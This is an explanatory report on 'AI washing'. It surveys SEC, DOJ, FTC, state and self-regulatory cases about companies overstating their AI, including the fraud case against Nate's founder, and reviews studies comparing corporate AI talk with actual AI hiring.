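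Nate raised about $34 million more in a second round that closed in June 2021. This time it told investors that its neural networks, a type of machine-learning model, could "understand HTML and transact on websites in the same way consumers do". On 11 June an employee confirmed in a message to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month, Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the new investors.

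Before the first round, the fund that asked about human involvement tried to check the claims by having an employee buy something through the app. The purchase went through, but that could not show whether software or a contractor had completed it. The fund would have learned more from Nate's internal records. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of investors' email addresses so that staff could complete those investors' orders quickly.

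Those records were hard to see even inside the company. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees the figures were a trade secret. The SEC also alleges that he ordered the engineers working on automation not to tell colleagues how the AI was progressing. If these allegations are true, most employees would not have known enough to warn investors.

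Nate later automated some orders. In the autumn of 2021, before the holiday shopping season, Saniger had engineers build bots, simple programs that follow set steps on particular websites. The bots reduced manual work, but the SEC treats them as further evidence against him because he had previously told investors that bots crashed whenever a shop changed its site, and had promised something more intelligent. It argues that investors had paid for a system that could expand to new shops without engineers preparing it for each one.

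In June 2022 the technology publication *The Information* cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Quinn Emanuel reports that Saniger allegedly still said people handled only tasks such as payment risk, data labelling and unusual purchases. Nate could not complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, and investors lost nearly everything they had put in. The charges came in April 2025, more than two years after press coverage and the loss of funding had ended the business.

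The SEC normally has five years to seek civil penalties. Nate received the first $4 million on 27 March 2020, and the SEC filed its complaint just over five years later, on 9 April 2025. That might have been too late to seek a penalty over that investment if Saniger had not agreed in February 2025 to pause the five-year period for two weeks.

Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC is also seeking penalties, the return of his gains and a ban on his serving as an officer or director of a public company. Saniger, a citizen of Spain and the US, waived extradition from Spain, pleaded not guilty and was free on a $250,000 bond by mid-2026. The criminal court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and scheduled a conference for 5 November.

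### What settlements leave open

Quinn Emanuel calls Saniger's case the first about AI disclosures to move towards trial instead of settling. The SEC itself wrote the findings in the earlier settlements, and no judge or jury weighed the evidence against a defence. Those findings show what the SEC considers unlawful but don't bind a court that hears a similar case. A guilty plea also does little to test the legal theory, because the defendant gives up the chance to dispute it.

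As a result, companies still have little guidance on common borderline claims. It is unclear how much human help makes "AI-powered" false, or whether a company that calls software that follows fixed rules "AI" has misstated a material fact. A court might also decide that investors care about a product's speed and cost, not how it works. That reasoning looks weak in Nate's case, because an investor asked how often people had to step in, and because a service that depends on human labour gets more expensive as orders grow.

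At trial, the two sides would probably dispute the wording of Saniger's answer about success rates. His lawyers could argue that his figures of 93% to 97% described an imagined group of users, since he attached that condition himself. Prosecutors could reply that the investor had asked about the failure rate "today" and that no reasonable reader would have guessed the true success rate was near zero. They could also cite the alleged concealment as evidence that Saniger knew the answer was misleading.

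Even convicting Saniger would settle only part of the law. The alleged gap between his claims and reality is extreme, so a conviction would give little guidance on a company that automates 70% of its orders and claims 95%. An acquittal would be just as hard to interpret if the jury thought that the investors had misunderstood him.

Juries can convict founders for claiming that their technology works when it does not. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that a federal jury in California convicted Japheth Dillman in August 2026 of deceiving investors by saying that his company's automatic trading platform was up and running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement. As reported, the case did not depend on whether the platform used AI, but the alleged lie about Nate is similar. The evidence may be harder to present in Saniger's case if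 jurors have to distinguish between AI, bots and manual work.

### Has enforcement weakened?

The SEC's overall activity has fallen sharply since 2024. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) compares the agency's results for the last three fiscal years, which end on 30 September.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Money ordered | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
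| Civil penalties | $2.1 billion | $7.2 billion | $343 million |
| Money returned to harmed investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |

The number of actions fell by 40% in two years. The money ordered also fell in both years, excluding one case that the SEC filed against Stanford International Bank in 2009. The SEC's *Addendum to Division of Enforcement Press Release Fiscal Year 2025* attributes $14.9 billion of the 2025 total to that case. The total jumped that year because of it, and the remainder was about $3 billion.

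The increase in money returned to investors is weak evidence of tougher enforcement. The SEC often distributes money years after it brings a case, so the $731 million may partly reflect the work of earlier officials. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the SEC has also lost hundreds of enforcement employees in two years. David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, says he is building a "nimble" programme and does not judge it only by the number of cases.

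Despite the general decline, the SEC may still be interested in AI washing. In February 2025 it replaced its crypto and cyber unit with a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose responsibilities include fraud involving AI. The SEC charged Saniger two months later. Woodcock describes his approach as "back to basics", with a focus on fraud in share offerings, accounting and disclosure. False claims about AI fit that description, particularly when a company makes them to raise money.

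The SEC has continued to bring such cases under Woodcock. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) charged Nathan Fuller, a Texas resident, with raising about $12.3 million from some 150 investors through false statements about a crypto trading scheme. He allegedly told them he would use "proprietary AI-based trading bots". This looks like an ordinary investment scam with AI added to the pitch, so it is weaker evidence of how the SEC would treat an established company that exaggerates a real product.

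Woodcock addressed such companies more directly in an interview with Reuters on 30 October 2026. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reported that the SEC was examining what AI companies tell investors, amid fears that circular deals have fed a bubble. In a circular deal, one company might invest in another that then spends the money on the investor's products, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Woodcock said that the agency's main concern was the accuracy of material information, and that "enforcement will be present" where companies fail to provide it.

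The SEC enforcement chief did not announce any new AI-washing cases. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that Reuters identified no company, filing or deal under examination. The concern about circular deals is also mostly whether revenue will last, and a company can mislead investors about that while describing its AI accurately.

Woodcock also said that SEC lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. That could include AI hushing, although none of the SEC cases described here accuses a company of hiding AI that it uses.

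Better detection could partly make up for fewer staff. WilmerHale expects the SEC's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, named after the federal government's current term for AI, to find anomalies earlier and speed up document review. The SEC can also pay insiders whose information leads to successful cases. In the 2026 fiscal year it awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers, up from $60 million to 48 people the year before. Insiders are especially useful in AI cases because an outsider who tests a product may not be able to tell that people, rather than AI, are doing the work.

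The evidence suggests that enforcement as a whole has weakened, at least in the number of cases and the size of penalties. There are too few AI-washing cases to show a trend, but the chance of punishment could still have fallen if companies now make many more claims about AI while the SEC brings a similar number of cases.

### Shareholder suits

Private suits can partly make up for a drop in government cases. In a class action, one or more shareholders sue on behalf of everyone who bought the company's shares while the alleged misstatement was inflating the price. Quinn Emanuel cites a count by Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, in which AI-related securities class actions roughly doubled from seven in 2023 to 15 in 2024, then barely rose to 16 in 2025.

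"AI-related" suits also include more than AI washing cases. A suit could concern an AI company's revenue or its failure to warn of a risk, rather than what its technology can do. The suits are accusations, and shareholders can sue after a company's share price falls even when nobody lied. But the count misses most disputes at private start-ups, where a few funds hold the shares and may prefer to negotiate or accept the loss.

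Shareholders face an early hurdle that the SEC does not. Under a 1995 US law, they must set out specific facts that strongly suggest scienter before they can normally demand the company's internal documents. In an AI case, those documents may contain the best evidence. The SEC could quote the message about Nate's automation rate because it had the power to investigate before suing. Shareholders usually have to rely on former employees, press reports or contradictory public statements.

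A shareholder suit can fail because the plaintiffs cannot show scienter, even when the company's strategy has disappointed investors. Law360's *Software Co. UiPath Beats Investor Suit Over Sales For Good* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a proposed class action against UiPath, which sells automation software. Shareholders had accused the company of falsely promoting the success of a new strategy. The judge found that their latest complaint had not fixed earlier faults and did not show that the defendants had intentionally inflated the share price. The ruling did not depend on claims about AI, but shareholders in an AI-washing suit would also have to show scienter.

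They must also show that the company's statement was more than puffery, since courts assume that reasonable investors do not rely on vague praise. The government's cases include both vague and specific language. No court has ruled on whether these phrases are puffery, so the table's assessments only estimate how easily someone could test them.

| Statement | Could someone test it? |
|---|---|
| Nate's app used "intelligent automation" | Barely. "Intelligent" has no agreed meaning, although "automation" suggests that software does at least some of the work. |
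| Delphia's AI could predict which companies were "about to make it big" | In part. The prediction is vague, but an outsider with access could check whether the firm used AI to make it. |
| Global Predictions was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | Yes, once the parties agree on what counts as AI. "First" and "regulated" are factual claims. |
| Nate's neural networks could buy from websites as consumers do | Yes. An engineer could check whether such networks existed and completed orders. |
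| Kubient's tool prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products | Yes. The company would need comparable results for its own tool and for the others. |

Numbers make a statement easier to test, but a claim without numbers can still be false. For example, "our AI completes every order" is false if the company has no working AI. Context can also give a vague phrase a definite meaning. "Intelligent automation" might be puffery on a billboard, but an investor who has just asked how often people intervene could reasonably take it as an answer.

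The puffery rule encourages cautious companies to replace precise claims with slogans. "AI-driven innovation" is safer in court than "our model handles 60% of customer requests", even when the second statement is true and much more useful. Penalties for specific claims that are false may therefore reduce lies but leave investors with less information about what a company's AI does.

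## What have consumer-protection authorities done about overstated AI?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection authority in the United States, enforces the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Since 2024 it has acted against companies that allegedly exaggerated a chatbot's legal skills, a scanner's ability to find weapons, or the profits that AI would bring to small investors. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

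### How the rules differ from securities law

To prove deception, the FTC must show a material misrepresentation or omission that was likely to mislead reasonable customers, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) explains. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any customer was actually misled. An executive who sincerely believes a false claim about AI has a defence to most securities-fraud claims, but the company can still lose a case brought by the FTC.

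Advertisers must also have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. Suppose a company advertises a translation tool as 90% accurate without testing it, and the tool scores 91% when tested after the FTC contacts the company. The claim was true, but the company still broke the rule. The FTC can therefore win a case by showing that a company lacked adequate evidence, without measuring how well the AI works.

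### Performance that nobody tested

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one point for $36 every two months. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, when a victim of assault chose DoNotPay's "Sue Now" feature, the chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident. It invited further questions but gave the same irrelevant reply to whatever the customer typed, then produced a half-page letter demanding money.

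The FTC argued that DoNotPay's advertisements told customers the service worked like a human lawyer and applied the relevant law to their case. DoNotPay therefore needed evidence for these claims, but its employees had not tested most of the legal features, and the company had not hired lawyers to check the results. On this reasoning, DoNotPay would have broken the law even if some of its letters were good.

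Other claims were false, according to the FTC, including DoNotPay's claim that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. Its chief executive had also promised the State Bar of California in January 2022 to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", but the company kept using it. The FTC did not need that broken promise to prove its case, although it would have been useful evidence of scienter (intent to deceive) in a securities suit.

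Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, supported the case. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he distinguished between holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as everyone else and regulating AI itself, which he said Congress had not authorised the FTC to do.

The FTC alleged that Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, while independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. The model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, although Workado said it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. An accuracy figure is of little use to buyers unless they know what kind of text it covers, because a detector can do well on student essays and badly on blog posts.

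### Safety and bias claims without support

Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to more than 800 schools in 40 states. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely advertised the scanners as able to detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

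These promises conflict. A scanner sensitive enough to catch more knives will also stop more people carrying binders and water bottles. If the 50% figure means that half of harmless visitors set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to search about 500 of them every morning, and would need staff to do it. Evolv advertised the first two promises together, though it could probably have met either one by giving up the other.

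IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it claimed. IntelliVision had created variants of those images. Training on variants can help software handle poor lighting or an odd angle, but variants add no new people, so they do little to show that the software works equally well for different groups.

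### Promised earnings

Air AI sold business coaching, support services and licences to resell them. The FTC (2025) alleged that it advertised "conversational AI" that could replace customer service staff and told buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars. Disproving the claim about the AI would take some testing. The earnings claim is easier to challenge because sellers of business opportunities must give buyers documents to support any such claim. The FTC alleged that Air AI failed to provide these documents, made false claims about profitability and refused refunds to people who qualified for them.

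AI was a smaller part of the pitch in the Ascend case. The FTC said the company charged people tens of thousands of dollars to open online shops and required them to spend tens of thousands more on stock, while claiming to use AI and its own software to maximise their success. Customers allegedly lost at least $25 million. As with the SEC's case against Joonko's founder, the alleged scheme could have worked without AI. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists several similar cases, including one against Click Profit, which said an "AI supercomputer" powered its online shops.

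### What companies had to do

All six companies settled. The table shows what each agreed to.

| Company | Date and stage of the order | Money | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | November 2024, filed in court | None announced | Certain schools may cancel their contracts; no unsupported claims about detecting weapons |
| DoNotPay | January 2025, final | $193,000 | Notice to customers who subscribed between 2021 and 2023; no claim to perform like a lawyer without evidence |
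| IntelliVision | January 2025, final | None announced | Reliable testing before any claim about accuracy or bias |
| Workado | August 2025, final | None announced | Evidence for accuracy claims; emails to eligible customers; four annual compliance reports |
| Ascend | August 2025, entered by a court | Monetary judgment and surrender of assets | Permanent ban on selling business opportunities or coaching |
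| Air AI | March 2026, filed in court | $50,000 paid towards an $18 million judgment | Ban on selling business opportunities |

Air AI's operators will pay less than 0.3% of the judgment because they could not afford the rest. A large judgment can therefore do little to compensate customers or deter misconduct.

The other cases yielded little money partly because of a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The Court held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, one of the FTC's main powers to sue, does not let it recover customers' money for ordinary deception. The FTC can seek refunds under another section when a company breaks a specific rule, such as its rule on business opportunities, which helps explain why the earnings cases produced larger judgments.

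The commissioners disagreed about the Evolv ruling. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed that there were grounds for a case against Evolv but objected to letting schools cancel their contracts, because releasing them from future payments would in effect give them a refund. Ferguson thought the FTC could require this, since Evolv was still benefiting from contracts it had won through false claims. If a school no longer trusts its scanners, the right to cancel may help it more than a promise of better advertising.

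A company that breaks a final FTC order can be fined up to $53,088 for each violation, according to the FTC's 2025 announcement about Workado. That penalty doesn't apply to the claims that led to the order, so a company making its first exaggerated claim may risk little more than legal fees, bad publicity and having to withdraw the claim.

### The Rytr dispute

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews, among other things. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving users the means to deceive people. That December, a majority of commissioners approved a settlement order that banned Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials. A year later, when the FTC had only two members left, it set the order aside.

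The original case was based on the reviews the tool generated, which, according to the complaint quoted by Inside Privacy, contained specific, often material details that had nothing to do with what the user had typed. A user might enter only "dog shampoo" and receive a story about a spaniel's itchy skin. Some users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that the FTC under its former chair, Lina Khan, concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews.

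In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and his fellow commissioner Mark Meador rejected this reasoning. They said that a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive in at least three situations:

- It provides deceptive marketing material.
- It sells something that is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to deceive.

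The commissioners found that none of these applied. Rytr had not written marketing material for its users, and an honest customer could use the tool to draft a review and then edit it. The complaint also did not allege that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew of one. The commissioners rejected the separate charge of unfairness because the complaint had not shown that consumers were likely to suffer substantial injury, or that any injury outweighed the tool's benefits.

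Ferguson had argued in his 2024 dissent that, under the theory, makers of pencils and word processors would also be liable. The comparison is weak because a pencil does not invent a customer's experience. A better objection is that there was no evidence anyone had published a fake review. But a company that sees one account generate thousands of reviews arguably has reason to ask why, and the FTC could have investigated this further.

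The commissioners also had a policy reason for reopening the case. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change or withdraw any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Rytr agreed to the withdrawal, so no court decided which side was right about the law.

The reversal does not protect companies that exaggerate what their own AI can do. The FTC had accused Rytr of helping others to deceive, and its order withdrawing the settlement cites DoNotPay as an example of a case it would still bring. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) sees a shift from pursuing the makers of tools to pursuing people who use them to publish fake reviews.

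Even so, an early-2026 analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, found that the FTC appeared to have largely stopped bringing cases about what AI products can do. Any change was not immediate, because the FTC brought the Workado case under Ferguson in April 2025. Its complaint against Air AI that August also challenged claims about replacing staff, although promised earnings were a large part of that case.

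### What the states have done

Texas reached a settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals generative AI that summarised patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement made by AI. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures.

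To support a claim of less than one severe error in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check some 300,000 summaries without finding one. This is because finding no severe errors in n summaries gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A hospital could not check that many in a short trial, so it has to rely on the supplier's evidence.

States have since used consumer law against harmful uses of AI as well as exaggerated claims about it. In July 2025 Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a student-loan company that the state said had used discriminatory AI to screen applicants. The case concerned how the AI treated applicants, so it is not an example of AI washing.

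### The FTC's July 2026 proposal

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would extend deception from what a company says about its AI to how it designs the AI. The FTC (2026) argues that customers expect objective and accurate answers, so a company may deceive them if it secretly distorts its system's output to pursue an ideological goal. Under this theory, a company's changes to its model could make even an ordinary claim of accuracy an overstatement.

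The FTC would apply the theory even when a company changes its AI to comply with a state law. It says that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to force companies to alter output to serve the state's ideological aims, and that federal law would override such a law wherever the two conflict. The law firm BCLP (2026) notes that the proposal emphasises telling consumers about such steering instead of banning it, so a company might avoid the charge of deception by disclosing it.

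The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia asked the FTC to drop the proposal. In a reply submitted by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), they argue that AI output is never neutral, because developers shape it through their choice of training data and methods. They also say that customers expect products to comply with the law and that preventing discrimination does not make a model less accurate.

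That last claim is too sweeping. Suppose a hiring model learns from the past decisions of a company that favoured young applicants. Removing the preference will make the model worse at predicting whom the company would have hired, but may make it better at finding people who can do the job. Whether it has become less accurate depends on what it is supposed to predict. The FTC would have to show what customers had been led to expect, and could not rely on a general assumption about accuracy.

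The states also argue that only Congress and the courts can decide that federal law overrides state law. They point out that Colorado repealed its original act and passed an amended version in May 2026. The EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, adds that the proposal would violate the right to free speech by letting the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its vagueness would make it easier for officials to improperly pressure developers.

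Public comments closed on 31 July 2026, after which Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) listed the proposal as under consideration. Even a final version would have limited legal weight, since BCLP describes a policy statement as the least binding form of agency guidance, but it could still influence companies that would rather not test the theory in court.

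### Advertising self-regulation and the UK

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds, also requires companies to hold evidence for objective claims before they publish them. It can publish a ruling against a company and tell it to withdraw an advertisement, but it cannot impose fines. If an exaggerated claim about AI breaks consumer law, the Competition and Markets Authority, a government body, can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

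The National Advertising Division, part of the US non-profit BBB National Programs, reviews advertisements, often in response to complaints from competitors. In 2025 it recommended that Apple change or drop the words "Available Now" in advertising for Apple Intelligence, because some of the advertised features had not been released. Apple disagreed with part of the finding but agreed to comply.

The same body questioned Microsoft's claims that its AI assistant Copilot made people more productive. Microsoft relied on a survey in which users said they were more productive, but the survey didn't measure how much work they did. The division cannot force a company to follow its recommendations, but it can refer the case to the FTC if the company refuses. Competitors have the expertise to spot weak evidence and a commercial reason to complain, so this system can review claims that a busy government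 agency might leave alone.

### Which claims the cases reach

Consumer law works best against specific claims a company makes to its customers, including schools and hospitals. It can stop a careless exaggeration before anyone proves it caused harm. It is much less useful against puffery such as "smarter with AI".

Hidden human labour of the kind alleged at Nate is also hard for consumer-protection authorities to tackle. Customers can see a failed weapons scan or a poor legal letter, but people who receive what they ordered have little reason to complain.

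Developers often replace or modify the models behind their products, so a test of last year's model may be poor evidence of how well the current one works. The orders against Workado and IntelliVision require evidence for claims about performance but give other companies little guidance on how often they need to repeat their tests.

In the six cases in the table, the FTC did not accuse any company of hiding its use of AI. The cases are a poor guide to how common exaggeration is, because the FTC chooses which companies to pursue and cannot investigate every claim.

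## How far do companies' statements about AI match what they do?

Some US studies find that companies that talk a lot about AI employ more AI specialists than companies that say little. But an increase in how much a company talks about AI does little to predict whether it will hire more of them. Most of the AI language that large US companies have added to their filings since 2023 does not describe AI they are using. How much a company says about AI is therefore a poor guide to what it does, although researchers still don't know how many companies mislead their readers.

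### Comparing words with deeds

Researchers usually start by counting AI terms in annual reports or in managers' prepared remarks on earnings calls. Many then use a language model to discard passages that mention AI only in passing. For evidence of what a company does, researchers look at its patents, its spending or, most often, the number of its employees whose online CVs mention AI skills. Ju, for example, searched LinkedIn profiles for 67 terms and counted anyone with at least one of them in a job title or list of skills. Employees write these profiles themselves, so a company can't inflate them as easily as it can a speech.

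In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) examines how much of the AI language in company filings describes AI in use, whether or not the description is true. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, compare what companies in China say about AI with what they do.

| Study | Words | Deeds | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Prepared remarks on earnings calls by 721 US companies, 2016–2024 | Share of jobs whose descriptions contain AI terms | Does talk predict later AI staff? |
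| Ju | Passages about past or current AI investment in annual reports by 3,862 US companies, 2011–2023 | Share of US employees with AI skills | Does a company rank higher among its peers for words than for staff? |
| Karasan | 26,279 AI passages in filings by S&P 500 companies, 2017–2025 | None | What share of the passages describes AI in use? |
| Wen and Guo | AI terms in Chinese companies' reports, combined with a score for exaggeration in their slides, 2018–2025 | Patents, intangible assets and pay of technical staff | Does talk predict later investment? |

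### Does talk lead to hiring?

Li analysed 20,135 quarterly observations of companies outside the technology sector. Li used ChatGPT to determine from the AI passages in each call such things as whether the company was investing in AI and whether it relied on other companies to develop it. Li kept only passages about AI that a company was developing itself, since that work should show up in its workforce.

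In the July 2025 draft, companies that talked more about AI had more AI staff up to two years later. The link disappeared when Li compared each company with its own past. Suppose a large manufacturer mentions AI ten times per call and has 50 AI engineers, while a small one mentions it once and has two. The company that talks more about AI has more AI staff. But if the large manufacturer starts mentioning AI 20 times per call and still has 50 engineers two years later, the extra talk did not predict any growth in its AI staff. Li's estimates are consistent with at most a very small effect, although errors in measuring talk would also push them towards zero.

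Before 2019, companies that talked more about AI tended to add AI staff afterwards. Six of Li's eight quarterly estimates for that period were statistically significant, but none was in the later period. Li interprets this change as a growing gap between rhetoric and action, but it could also mean that more companies were buying AI instead of building it. Li tried to exclude statements about purchased AI, but that works only if the company mentions its supplier.

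Li's 2026 conference poster, the newest version of the study, defines talk differently but reports the same main result. The July draft used statements about current investment, while the poster uses plans to develop AI in-house. Plans are a better test of follow-through, because a company that truthfully says it has an AI team may not need to hire anyone else. However, a company can honestly make a plan and then abandon it, which Ju would call "AI wishing" rather than AI washing.

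The poster counts 246 cases up to mid-2022 in which a company talked about such plans and then hired no AI staff for two years. These cases were more common among smaller companies and concentrated in manufacturing. If the sample was about the same size in every quarter, they make up less than 2% of the observations. A company with grand plans that hired even one data scientist would not be counted.

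Other studies disagree about whether companies that write more about AI already have more AI staff. Cao, Liu and colleagues, in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, found that what US companies wrote about AI in annual reports was closely related to the number of AI jobs they advertised. Ju found almost no relationship between what companies wrote in annual reports and the AI staff they already had. One possible reason for the difference is that companies also write their job advertisements, so a company that wants to look advanced can fill both its annual report and its advertisements with AI terms.

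Li's main sample leaves out companies that never mentioned AI, so it misses any that hid their use of AI by staying silent. In a broader comparison in the July draft, companies that had AI staff at some point account for 52% of the observations, but companies that ever talked about AI account for only 37%. At least 15% of the observations therefore come from companies that had AI staff but never talked about AI on an earnings call. Many of these companies may have had nothing to hide, since a retailer with two data scientists, for example, has little reason to mention them to analysts.

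### How investors respond

Talking about AI seems to raise a company's share price only briefly. According to Li's poster, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk went with a 0.2% rise in share price, relative to the market, in the three days around an earnings announcement. That gain turned into a 1.9% loss within a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff went with no change at first, but with a 9.3% gain after 12 months.

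The long-run figures changed a good deal between versions. In the July draft, only companies that talked about AI but had no AI staff afterwards lost their early gains, and the estimated benefit of having more AI staff was about 25% at the longest horizons. That estimate fell by more than half between versions, so it is too unstable for investors to use in judging how much AI staff are worth. It also does not show that hiring caused the gains, because companies with good prospects can afford more specialists.

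Li also found that companies about to sell new shares talked much more about AI on calls within a week of the offering, though they had no more AI staff. Investors rewarded this talk roughly seven times as strongly as at other times. This fits the theory that managers exaggerate most when the current share price matters most.

Specialist investors were harder to impress. In the July draft, funds that focus on AI companies were more likely to hold a company's shares if it had more AI staff. Talk about AI also attracted a few of these funds, but the effect disappeared if the company had no AI staff the following year.

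Wen and Guo found a similar pattern in China. Shares of companies with high washing scores outperformed for three to six months after a disclosure, then underperformed over the next six. Funds that invest for the long term tended to sell these shares, partly because of what they learned from visiting the companies.

### Ranking companies against their peers

Ju's method can identify hushing as well as washing. It sorts each company's peers into ten equal groups, or deciles, by how much they say about their AI investment, and again by their share of AI staff. The company's score is its disclosure decile minus its staffing decile. A hypothetical company in the ninth decile for disclosure and the third for staffing would score 9 − 3 = +6, which suggests washing. If the two deciles were reversed, it would score −6, which suggests hushing.

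Barrios and colleagues (2025) use a simpler rule. According to Ju, they label a company an AI washer if it is in the top third for AI disclosure and the bottom third for AI staff. The rule does not separate companies that hush from those whose disclosure matches their staffing. It would also label about one company in nine a washer even if disclosure and staffing were unrelated, since ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9.

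Neither method can show how common washing or hushing is. If one company moves up the ranking for words, another must move down, so the scores in a complete peer group without ties always average zero. If ten honest rivals all started claiming twice as much AI as they have, their ranks would stay the same and they would still look honest.

Ju's average score is −0.93 for annual reports and +0.54 for earnings calls. At least half of the annual observations contained no relevant AI language, which creates many ties, and each company has its own set of peers. Either could shift the average without any change in honesty, so the scores don't establish that companies understate their AI use in annual reports and overstate it in earnings calls.

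The scores are also least useful for companies at the extremes, because a company in the top decile for AI staff cannot score above zero, however much it exaggerates, and one in the bottom decile cannot score below zero.

Ju tested the measure against shareholder lawsuits over alleged AI washing. Of the lawsuits against companies with positive scores, 87% involved the highest-scoring fifth. This is encouraging, but the test left out companies with zero or negative scores, so it does not show how many accused companies the measure would miss. Ju also found that buying shares in the lowest-scoring companies and betting against the highest-scoring ones would have earned 3.3% over the following year, which suggests investors were slow to notice the gap.

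### Pressure from rivals

Ju's finding that competition usually leads companies to AI-wash is based on these scores. The study measures competitive pressure by comparing rivals' total research spending over five years, weighted toward closer competitors and recent years, with the company's own. Companies under more pressure had higher scores the following year.

A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure had a modest effect, raising the score by 0.784, less than one decile. That is 14.9% of the scores' standard deviation of 5.249.

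Ju also reports that pressure increased AI disclosure by 1.34 standard deviations and AI staff by 0.48. Effects that large are hard to reconcile with models that explain only about a fifth of the variation between companies, so the direction of these results is more credible than their size.

A company that spends little on research will appear to face heavy pressure by this measure, and it may also have few AI staff. That alone could make pressure and washing appear linked. To rule this out, Ju looked at rivals in other states that had introduced tax credits for research. The credits encourage rivals to spend more but should not directly affect the company. Washing still increased with pressure, which makes it more likely that competition was the cause.

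According to a newer abstract of Ju's study, the effect disappears when companies have more to lose by revealing their plans to rivals. The study also finds that companies that overstate their AI use under pressure raise more capital than those that report accurately, but run less efficiently and produce slightly less AI innovation.

### More talk about AI, but less of it about use

Karasan looks only at what companies say about AI, which avoids the problem of measuring what they do. The study counts operational-use statements, which report current use of AI, in 33,064 annual, quarterly and other reports filed with the SEC.

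| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.31 | 185.38 | 6.3 times as many |
| Operational-use statements per 100 filings | 7.55 | 24.94 | 3.3 times as many |
| Operational-use share of AI passages | 25.76% | 13.45% | Down 12.31 percentage points |

The three rows are consistent, since 7.55 divided by 29.31 is 25.76% and 24.94 divided by 185.38 is 13.45%. The share of AI passages that described AI in use roughly halved because AI passages grew almost twice as fast as statements about use. Of the 156 passages that companies added per 100 filings, only about 17 described AI in use.

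Karasan calls this dilution, as opposed to displacement. Suppose a retailer's annual report contains four passages about AI, one of which describes a forecasting model it uses. If a later report contains 20 passages and three describe models in use, the useful information has increased but been diluted, because its share has fallen from 25% to 15%. If none of the 20 describes AI in use, general talk has displaced the useful information. In Karasan's data, investors got more information about how companies use AI but had to read much more text to find it.

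The extra text was mostly general or unclear statements, which rose from 66% to 81% of AI passages. The share about plans barely changed. Many general statements, including warnings about the risks of AI, may be honest, so a fall in the share about operational use is not evidence of AI washing.

Companies appear to have begun talking more about AI before they reported using more of it. Between 2022 and 2023, passages about AI rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while statements about using AI in operations stayed at about nine. Those statements then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Companies may have needed a year or so to put new tools into use, or may have waited to see what others disclosed. Karasan did not test either explanation.

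The study also shows how much language models can miss. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen classified the passages and identified 3,049 operational-use statements. An annotator then checked 1,000 passages, and the results implied that about 590 of the 3,049 were wrong and that the model had missed nearly 1,900 others, so Karasan raised the estimate to 4,345. This correction increased the operational share over the whole period from 11.6% to 16.5%.

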